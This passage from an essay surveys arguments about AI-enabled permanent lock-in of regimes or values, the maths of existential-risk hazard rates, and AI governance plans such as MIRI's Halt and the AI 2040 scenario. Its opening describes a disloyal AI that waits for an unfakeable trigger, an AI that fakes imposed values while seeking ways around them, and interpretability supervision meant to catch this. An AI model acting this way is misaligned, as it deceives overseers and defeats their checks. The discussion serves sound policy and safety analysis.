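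Nobody yet knows how to make the loyal model that lock-in would require. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. They argue that AI of roughly human ability would be enough, that its values need only be close to what the founders wanted, and that a regime without rivals could use methods too slow and expensive for a competing company. But the regime would gain this last advantage only after defeating its rivals, and until then it would have the same reasons to hurry as they do.

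Testing loyalty is also hard, because a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that its testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising any AI that receives an unprecedented input like this, and reading its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. They think a regime willing to commit the resources could probably make AI transparent enough. Developers are still far from that, judging by Pachocki's warning that monitoring is getting worse.

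*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the more basic objection that an AI that can weigh reasons will treat values imposed under threat of retraining as outside constraints, and will pretend to hold them while looking for ways around them. It proposes instead that AIs come to share some human values, such as happiness and creativity, and be accepted as agents in their own right. If the objection is correct, a tyrant's AI officials would be plotting from the start. But it is a prediction about minds that don't exist yet, and training might instead produce an AI that wants what the constitution requires and has no other aims to hide.

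Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their argument than about storage and defence. They know of no credible objection to completely stable AI values, but can't rule out every way values might drift. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI systems to rule rather than ordinary politics to continue, and they leave open whether that order would be stable.

### Keeping out rivals and disasters

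The last step assumes a coalition that already dominates the world, whether by outgrowing the others or by agreement among the great powers. To stay in charge, it would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or settling space without permission.

In the most extreme version of AI surveillance, one loyal AI watches each person day and night. In 2022, computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. Eight billion watchers would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in price would cut this to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. Their main doubt is about computer security,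 because one attack might disable a centralized world but couldn't disable a divided one in the same way.

"AGI and Lock-in" treats natural disasters as a lesser threat to lock-in. Ord estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that one will destroy humanity or permanently end civilization this century. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and an AI civilization with nuclear power could keep running until the dust cleared.

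Aliens are the biggest exception, since they might be stronger when the two civilizations meet, though that is probably billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They think their arguments robustly support a weaker claim, that such stability should be given a probability of at least 20 percent.

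### Lasting effects without a total lock-in

MacAskill's argument doesn't require complete lock-in. He was answering people who think that, apart from extinction, nothing done now can predictably affect the distant future, because later events will cancel out its effects. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the next thousand years, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won.

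MacAskill calls such effects persistent path-dependence. He finds "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a trap with no exit, and he is just as worried about powerful people who could change course but keep choosing not to. He sees a dictator who could restore elections but almost certainly never will as a clear case. Sienicki and Sienicki would find that case debatable, because they ask whether people still have a realistic way back.

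Some of the developments he lists would give people more control over the future:

- AI systems could enforce a constitution within a country or a treaty between countries.
- Rulers could live for ever. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin.
- Parents and governments could choose the values of the next generation. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel.
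- People could alter their own minds, for example to make their faith in a religion immune to evidence.

Other developments would remove sources of disruption. Society might run out of major technologies to invent, power might gather in a few hands, or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone.

None of these developments has to fix everything to matter. If six of them each had an independent 10 percent chance of making some early choice last, the chance that at least one did would be 47 percent. But they aren't independent, because MacAskill expects most of them to follow from the same burst of AI-driven invention. If that burst doesn't come, most of them won't arrive soon.

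Partial control can also grow. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government becomes permanent depends on how its risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent, the government will almost certainly fall eventually, but it has a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty periods, or about ten million years. If the risk halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81 percent.

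On this account, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for a lasting lock-in, because a short period of secure power might give them enough time to develop it. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach that point. He expects the spread in how good or bad the long-run future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, so it is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the mechanisms.

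### Old states and rotting software

No human institution has lasted even a hundredth as long as the periods in these arguments. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) covers 324 premodern states over 5,000 years. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. The archaeologist Tim Kohler concluded that droughts and other disasters were often only triggers, and that their effect depended on a society's internal condition (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*).

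This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a regime permanent by protecting it from outside shocks. Even if the annual risk of collapse stayed constant at a hypothetical 0.5 percent, fewer than one state in a hundred would last another thousand years.

Hanson suspects that decay is a general property of large unified systems. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that programmers patch software until its parts depend on one another so heavily that nobody can safely change anything, and its owners replace it. Law codes grow tangled in the same way, and older firms grow more slowly. Industries and ecosystems stay healthy because new competitors replace the decaying ones, but a world government would have no competitors.

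MacAskill answers the argument from history by comparing history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. A long record of change doesn't show that change will continue if its causes disappear. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that would reliably represent them after their deaths.

His reply is stronger against the record of human states than against Hanson's point about software, because AI officials would be software too. Restoring them from a stored original would undo any decay in the officials, but it wouldn't simplify the laws, procedures and machines around them, which would have grown more complex.

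An end to technological progress would help a regime last. Software decays largely because people keep adapting it to new hardware and new demands, and there would be fewer of both. The end of invention would also remove a cause of political upheaval. But nobody knows when that will happen. A regime founded this century would first have to survive what might be the fastest period of invention in history, or be strong enough to suppress every invention that threatened it.

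### Rivals and distant settlements

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. Digital minds may never die, but their governments could still attack one another. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he gives three ways this competition might still end. The first developer of very advanced AI might quickly become too strong to attack, the great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to cross the borders, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to conquer.

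Space settlers light years apart can't easily supervise one another, so their values could diverge. Finnveden and colleagues think that each expedition could prevent this by carrying an exact copy of the same values, together with rules for settling any differences when two groups meet again. If different powers send out their own expeditions, cultures will vary, but territorial boundaries might still stay fixed. When nobody can conquer a star system, its first owners can keep it for as long as they like, so a few years of racing or bargaining on Earth could decide who owns most of the galaxy. This depends heavily on defence remaining easier than attack, and earlier defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when attackers found ways to overcome them.

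Karnofsky also describes a future in which competition never ends but has a predictable result. If the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings always win, they will eventually fill the galaxy, whoever governs any particular part of it. The general character of such a world could be as settled as under a dictator, even though everything in it kept changing.

Hanson (2022) doubts that immortal minds would lead to permanent rule. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that bacteria, which biologists long thought immortal, compete fiercely, and that firms, clubs and nations can outlive their members while their values change greatly. He thinks that only the kind of sudden leap he debated with Yudkowsky could give a single power control of everything, and that even then alien rivals would arrive in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that lock-in could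 last for ever, but the difference between a billion years and for ever would hardly matter to the people living under such a regime.

### Would rulers give up the option to change?

Rulers might not want to bind themselves. A dictator might hand over power or have second thoughts, and a democracy might prefer to leave decisions to later generations. Karnofsky says that elected governments have generally tried to improve their societies, which gives them a reason to allow change.

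He also argues that a society that keeps its options open can close them in any later year, while one that has closed them may never be able to reopen them. If the yearly chance of closing them were a steady 0.1 percent, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63 percent. The argument is weaker if each generation that refuses makes the next more likely to refuse, for example by building strong institutions to prevent lock-in.

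Self-defence is the most likely motive for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up invention and politics so much that human leaders might live through centuries' worth of upheaval. To stay safe for even a normal lifetime, they might need AI enforcers and close surveillance, and once these were in place, extending their rule might take little more effort. MacAskill adds that leaving the future open can look reckless to people of any political belief. Neither a liberal nor a fascist government would want to risk being succeeded by the other.

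### A ruler, a set of values or a ban

People who argue about lock-in may have quite different things in mind.

| Permanent feature | What could still change | What could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ruler | The ruler's opinions and policies | Overthrow, resignation or a quarrel among the ruler's copies |
| A set of values | Who governs, and how | New interpretations or a change of heart |
| A ban | Almost everything else | One serious breach |

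An immortal ruler's values could still change, because people change their minds over an ordinary lifetime and an immortal would have far longer to do so. Copying the ruler might make the outcome even less stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind would each care about their own happiness and could come into conflict, so a Politburo made up entirely of Stalins might soon start purging its own members.

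Values can also outlast rulers. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research on Italian cities, where civic cooperation still reflects whether a city governed itself in the Middle Ages, despite centuries of changing regimes. MacAskill thinks the American founders' values may persist in a similar way, on a much larger scale, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI systems enforce institutions based on the founders' ideals. He considers the survival of values much more important than that of any particular person or government.

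A ban is probably the easiest of the three to specify. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could disagree with its makers about borderline cases and still do its job, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. The rest of society could go on changing, and many people who would never accept a permanent ruler might accept this arrangement. But the enforcer would need to be stronger than anyone who might break the ban, and it could use that strength for other purposes. MacAskill warns that the world might first commit to only a few minimal moral rules and then be led, step by step, to a much more thorough lock-in.

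## One dangerous period or a risk that never ends: Ord and Thorstad

An enforced ban on weapons of mass destruction would be one way to make civilization safe for good. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity needs lasting safety of some kind soon, because people have gained the power to destroy their own future but have hardly grown wiser. *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes his conclusion that this is "unsustainable", and that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, most likely, lose its long-term potential. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In a Future of Life Institute interview, also titled *The Precipice*, he said that "what we do now will define the whole future".

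Ord's goal is existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reaching it involves addressing the immediate dangers and building safeguards that keep later risks low. He doesn't expect the risk to reach zero. He thinks of the total risk over the future as a budget that all generations have to share.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a limited period of danger the "time of perils". The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that the present risk is high, but in *High risk, low reward* (2023) he asks why it should fall and stay low. If new technology made the world dangerous, newer technology might make it more dangerous.

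### When a continuing risk resembles a single test

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Three imaginary worlds show that much depends on how this rate changes over time.

| Risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single 20 percent risk, then safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |
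| 0.5 percent a year, constant | 61% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 percent a year at first, halving every 30 years | 82% | 81% | 81% |

The last row follows from a short calculation. If the hazard rate at time t is h(t), the chance of surviving a very short interval dt is 1 − h(t)dt, which is almost exactly exp(−h(t)dt). Multiplying these chances together adds up the exponents, so the chance of surviving until time T is

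S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

In the last row, the hazard starts at h and declines at a steady rate k, so h(t) = h × exp(−kt). The total hazard over all time is h/k, and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−h/k). The hazard halves every 30 years, so k is ln 2 ÷ 30, or about 0.0231 a year. Then h/k is 0.005 ÷ 0.0231, or about 0.216, and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.216), or about 0.81.

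This world has no last day of danger and no decisive event. But half of its total hazard comes in the first 30 years and about 90 percent in the first century, so a historian writing a thousand years later could fairly describe that early period as a test that humanity passed.

People living with the risk would find it much harder to tell whether the hazard was constant or falling. After ten years, the chance of having survived is 95.1 percent with the constant hazard and 95.6 percent with the falling one, so a decade without disaster is hardly evidence for either. They would need to know what causes the risk and whether those causes are weakening.

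A falling hazard isn't always enough for permanent survival, either. Suppose it drops to half its starting level after 30 years, a third after 60, a quarter after 90, and so on. The chance of survival is then 59 percent after 1,000 years and 21 percent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner explain in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that permanent survival is possible only if the hazard adds up to a finite total over all future time.

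Ord's own example meets this condition. *What is existential security*, a post that collects passages from his book, quotes a case in which the risk is 1 percent in the first century and falls by a tenth in each later one. Humanity then has a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stayed at 1 percent, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. According to the post, a steady risk would also suffice if it were low enough, since a risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

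### What removing one century's risk is worth

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, or four centuries if r is 20 percent. Removing all of this century's risk but none of any later century's raises that to only five, because people face the same risk again in the next century.

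If 10,000 safe centuries follow this one, however, removing the 20 percent risk adds a fifth of 10,001 centuries, or about 2,000. Removing the same risk is then worth 2,000 times as much as before because of the safe centuries that follow.

In the simple model, safety work is less valuable when the permanent risk is higher, although people who think the risk is high usually take that as a reason to prioritize such work. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2 percent, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20 percent, because humanity is then much less likely to survive into later centuries.

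Thorstad looked for ways around this result. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of the present century's value. He found that the best way to reconcile a high present risk with an enormous value for reducing it was to assume a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent.

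| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend and should do almost anything to get through it. The second will be safe only after a year, and she has almost no chance of surviving that long, so she is better off enjoying the days she has.

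The same reasoning applies to public priorities. Suppose a programme could remove all existential risk for the next 30 years without changing what happens later. If the hazard halves every 30 years, the programme would raise the chance of permanent survival from 81 to 90 percent. If the annual hazard stays at 0.5 percent, it would raise expected survival from 200 to 230 years. A government should therefore spend heavily on near-term risk if the hazard is falling, but if it is constant, the government has more reason to help people alive today and to look for measures that keep reducing the risk for centuries.

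Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. A century of life for all humanity is still very valuable, and he allows that some safety projects may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive now.

Uncertainty also weakens his objection. A government that sees a 1 percent chance of the 10,000 safe centuries and a 99 percent chance of a permanent 20 percent risk per century should still value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the outcome it considers unlikely, so the strength of the case depends on whether 1 percent is reasonable.

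### Wisdom, space and a very large fall in risk

Risk would have to fall enormously for humanity to have even a one in five chance of lasting a billion years. The average risk per century could be no more than about one in six million, and Ord's estimate for the present century is about a million times higher. Arguments about the long-term future often obscure this gap, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period as a mistake.

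Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, much as a person does when growing up. Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how far it would reduce the risk. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. He infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to that country. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

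The figure of 20 measures how much more a united world would care, not how much safer it would be. Two rivals in an arms race might each care deeply about survival and still be unable to stop alone. An agreement could remove most of the danger without making either care more. But arms races are only one source of risk, and agreements can break down.

Ord's better argument is that institutions can keep working after people have built them. An agency that learns to manage dangerous technologies may help in every later century, in which case risk would fall even if effort stayed constant. He also suggests that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, but nobody knows how many remain. The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes that a hundred years ago people could hardly have imagined most of today's worst existential risks.

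Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural disasters make up so little of Ord's one-in-six total risk that removing them all would barely change it. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and he thinks people able to spread a deadly disease over the whole Earth could probably carry it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, but humanity probably won't build them for many millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

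In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. He considers the questions this raises too difficult to settle in his paper. The omission matters because such an authority is one of the few proposals that might reduce risk a millionfold. It would need the kind of permanence that Finnveden and colleagues describe. People would also first have to survive the creation of the AI, which many who think the present risk is high count among the greatest dangers.

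### Can economic growth pay for safety?

Thorstad gives more credit to an economic argument. Some countries pollute more as they industrialize and then less once they are rich enough to pay for clean air. Economists call this rise and fall an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) suggests that existential risk could follow the same path, because humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety.

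Thorstad objected that the danger in this model came from consumption, while the people most worried about existential risk blame technology. He added that safety research can create new risks. Technology for deflecting asteroids could protect Earth, but someone could also use it to direct one towards Earth.

In the 2024 version, technology itself creates the danger. Let A be the most that society could consume and x the share of it that people do consume, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is then

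hazard = δ × A^α × x^β,

where δ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. In one simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If A doubles while people consume the same amount as before, x falls by half. The hazard doubles because of the technology and falls to a quarter because of the sacrifice, which leaves it at half its former level. Growth has paid for the extra safety without anybody having to consume less than before.

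People would choose to spend the gains on safety because, as they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable. But if the benefit of extra consumption declines only slowly, they don't buy enough safety. In the borderline case, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t (where t is time), which is so slow that catastrophe is still certain in the end.

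The simulation starts from a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which rises for about 25 years and then falls. The hazard eventually halves about every 170 years, so the dangerous period lasts for centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever in the simulation is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the illustration clear, and the 65 percent is not a forecast.

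They also found that slowing technology can increase the total danger. Permanent stagnation would leave humanity facing the same hazard every year until a catastrophe happened. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time at a dangerous level of technology.

The model's result depends largely on two assumptions. One is that β is larger than α, so that a growing society can always reduce the hazard without consuming less. If that is false, the only lasting escape in the model is to reduce consumption to nothing. The other is that governments choose the best policy. Thorstad doubts this because safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather let the others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers his criticism of the earlier one, but they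 accept that a serious and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. For instance, if safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, faster technological progress can outpace them and make catastrophe inevitable in a future that humanity could otherwise have survived.

The result is also less clear if the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from having it, which is how some economists model advanced AI. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, ten experiments are equally dangerous whether they take one year or ten, and only stopping would help. If the hazard rises with the square of the speed of development, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total risk doubles.

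In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025) agreed with Thorstad that people had defended the time of perils hypothesis "surprisingly little, for its importance". In their abstract from that December, they write that where some risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. Growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so this is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

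### Tarsney and the events that cancel a success

Even if humanity reaches a good state, later events may cancel the benefit. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) considers two kinds of event after which it no longer matters whether an effort to save civilization succeeded. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization that was saved. Or, if the effort had failed, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and built a civilization anyway.

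If such events happen at a combined rate of r a year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is exp(−rt). Suppose a good form of government would last 10,000 years on average, and the bad one it replaced would have lasted 1,000. The rates are 0.0001 and 0.001, which add up to 0.0011, so the expected benefit halves about every 630 years. It fades mainly because the bad government would have ended fairly soon. How long an improvement makes a difference therefore depends on how long the alternative would have lasted, as well as on how long the improvement lasts.

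Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would give people about 10,000 additional years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent human extinction, for which he makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He supposes that if all humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that effort, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

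If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, this tiny increase is worth 0.00012 of a healthy year for every year that the difference lasts. To match the health programme, the difference must last about 83 million years on average, so events that would cancel it must occur at a rate below 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney thinks the evolution of another intelligent species could alone exceed that rate.

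Settling the galaxy would make the requirement much looser. If settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time. The research then does better than the health programme as long as cancelling events happen less than 0.000135 times a year, or about once every 7,400 years. The Earth-bound threshold also rises under less pessimistic assumptions than his. It reaches 0.006 a year if $1 million buys a one in ten billion improvement and life in the Solar System becomes 100 times as valuable as today.

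Nobody knows the true rate of cancelling events, so Tarsney argues that a decision-maker should average over the possibilities instead of picking one. This makes the case for preventing extinction much stronger, but it is troubling that very unlikely possibilities can account for the increase. If humanity settles the galaxy and cancelling events happen only once in a million years, the research is worth about 47 million times as much as the health programme. Even a one in a million chance that this is right would make the research 47 times as valuable on average. Someone who simply maximizes expected value should accept that conclusion, but someone who thinks it fanatical to let such remote possibilities decide would need better evidence that cancelling events are rare, which a few thousand years of recorded history can't provide.

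## Plans that aim at an end state and plans that keep choices open

Governments and AI companies have to plan without knowing whether the present danger will pass or how often later events would undo a success. Some plans start from a desired end state and work backward. Others specify only the next step and how to check its results.

Four questions help to compare the two kinds of plan: what would count as success, what would happen the day after, what would be lost by following the plan if the event it prepares for never came, and would the plan be ready if the event came early? Both possibilities are realistic. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes full recursive self-improvement as "not inevitable" but warns that it could arrive before most institutions are ready.

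### Popper's case against blueprints

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument against planning backward from an end state. He contrasted utopian engineering, in which planners start with a picture of the ideal society and reorganize everything to reach it, with piecemeal engineering, in which they look for the most urgent evils and try to remedy them one at a time.

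Popper preferred piecemeal reform because people can learn from it. If a government changes its pension system and pensioners become poorer, it knows roughly what went wrong and can change the system again. If it rebuilds all of society at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The planners also need great power, and they have strong reasons to silence anyone who complains. OpenAI's iterative deployment relies on much the same reasoning.

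The standard reply is that taking small steps fails when even one error is irreversible. Suppose a society tries 100 reforms, each with a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong. If it can repair the damage, it should expect about one failure, which it can learn from. If any failure would destroy it, its chance of getting through all 100 reforms is about 37 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first critical attempt is a version of this reply.

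The reply shows that planners need to know which steps they could reverse, and should be most cautious about the others. But it doesn't justify a blueprint, because rebuilding society to a design is itself an enormous step that may be impossible to reverse.

### MIRI's Off Switch and Halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI regard building superintelligence as irreversible. They think it would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with today's methods.

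Barnett and Scher's plan depends on what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means for countries to jointly stop dangerous AI development. Governments might, for example, track and control the specialized chips that frontier AI requires. Countries could use the Off Switch to impose a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it before they agree on whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt that AI could escape human control should want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and international instability.

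The Halt would end when researchers had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor the world's computers, and researchers would have to study systems that nobody was allowed to build. Understanding those systems could be difficult if, as Pachocki thinks, safety research advances together with AI.

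A Halt could also fail in any given year. If a secret project has a 1 percent chance each year of building superintelligence anyway, a 30-year Halt has a 74 percent chance of holding. At 0.1 percent a year, the Halt's chance is 97 percent. A Halt therefore gains time, and how much depends on how well countries enforce it.

Barnett and Scher ask what a successful end state would be for each of four possible futures. In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. In Light-Touch, as in today's world, private companies develop AI with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows.

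| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, which favour the plan they prefer. Even so, they rate none of the four futures as having a low risk of harmful lock-in. An organization that can stop AI development in every country for decades would be very powerful, and its members might find reasons to keep that power after the danger had passed. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the Halt is not a complete strategy.

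The US National Project has the clearest end state of the four but the worst ratings overall. Its definite goal does not make the steps needed to reach it any safer. To succeed, the United States would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, keep control of its own AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and then prevent whoever ran the project from seizing power.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. According to the paper itself, the treaty would have serious drawbacks, because inspections could leak sensitive information and the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets.

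### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario with a dated end state. The team, which also wrote AI 2027, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays it until 2040. The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it presents the plan's effects in the story as predictions.

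The deal has several parts:

- Governments track advanced chips, license the data centres that use them and audit one another, as *Introducing Plan A* explains.
- All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
- The two countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI computers if the deal broke down.
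- Companies in several countries then make their systems more capable slowly and together.

The slowdown would still feel very fast. The economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. People would have ten more years to prepare for superintelligence, but they would spend those years adjusting to enormous changes.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade before 2040 in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The plan aims at a chosen end state but keeps some of Popper's caution. If a new system behaved badly in 2033, governments could hold companies at the previous level while researchers found out why.

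Openness also addresses one of Barnett and Scher's doubts about deterrence by sabotage. They think this deterrence stays stable only if countries can see into one another's AI projects and disrupt them. Public research would make projects much easier to see into, but it would also give a secret project the latest methods.

The danger of a hidden data centre depends on what everyone else is doing. Under Plan A, it would have to compete with dozens of open companies that had far more computers, but under a complete halt it might be the only one in the world making progress. Slow joint development could therefore be safer than a halt if cheating is likely, while a halt is more attractive if inspectors can catch nearly every cheat.

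The arrival of superintelligence in 2040 would not settle who was in charge. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan spreads power across more companies and countries. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo's version of the deal has no single global regulator. This avoids the small committee that rules in AI 2027's slowdown ending. But the owners of several superintelligences could still come into conflict, so the world would need working agreements as much after 2040 as before.

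The scenario may also be too optimistic about private ownership. A reader of the launch post argued that a government that expected superintelligence would probably not leave it to private companies, and complained that the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government takeover of the American companies. If the reader is right, control might become concentrated well before 2040, even if the treaty worked.

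*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. The Japanese company Timewell summarizes them as sabotaging China (Plan B), using up some of the American lead on safety work (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, notes in *Plan A* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much detail. This makes the plans hard to compare. Plan A's problems are easier to find because it describes so many steps, and a vaguer plan may look better only because nobody has tried to write out how it would work.

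### A waystation with no final design

William MacAskill proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate condition from which people could reach a very good future, without deciding in advance what that future is. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he compares humanity to hikers lost in the wilderness. They may not know where they should end up, but they know they should climb to higher ground, where they can see more.

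Like Popper, he distrusts utopias. Past generations were confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found many of these visions appalling. He expects people in the future to feel the same about ours.

But he doesn't think piecemeal reform is enough for the transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to prioritize them. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner, while slower development would leave more time to improve security and cooperation. Disease and insecurity are both urgent, so tackling the most urgent problem first doesn't resolve the choice between faster and slower development.

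MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. People should also be able to reflect on their values, and good arguments should tend to win. MacAskill and Ord developed an earlier version of the idea called the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible viatopia.

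A viatopia would also have to be hard to overturn, which conflicts with the aim of keeping choices open. To protect a long debate, a society has to stop anyone from ending it by force, and may have to restrict dangerous technologies for as long as the debate lasts. It would need at least a limited form of lock-in, such as the enforced ban on weapons of mass destruction that Finnveden and colleagues discuss.

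It is also unclear when a long reflection would end. A Halt ends when researchers are confident that AI is safe, and experiments might eventually help to show this. A long reflection aims at agreement on what makes a good life, and no experiment can establish that people have reached the right answer. If they never agreed, a stage meant to be temporary could become permanent.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 for a "dynamist" vision of AI safety. She took the term from the writer Virginia Postrel, who used it for a society in which many people experiment under general rules and nobody directs the overall result. Toner worried that many proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe depend on central control. This concern clearly applies to a worldwide Halt, and it would apply to a viatopia if one authority had to protect it. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies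 fit her vision better, though they may be too weak if a single failure could be permanent.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes repeated checks with no final stage. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. Amodei rejects comparing AI development to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds.

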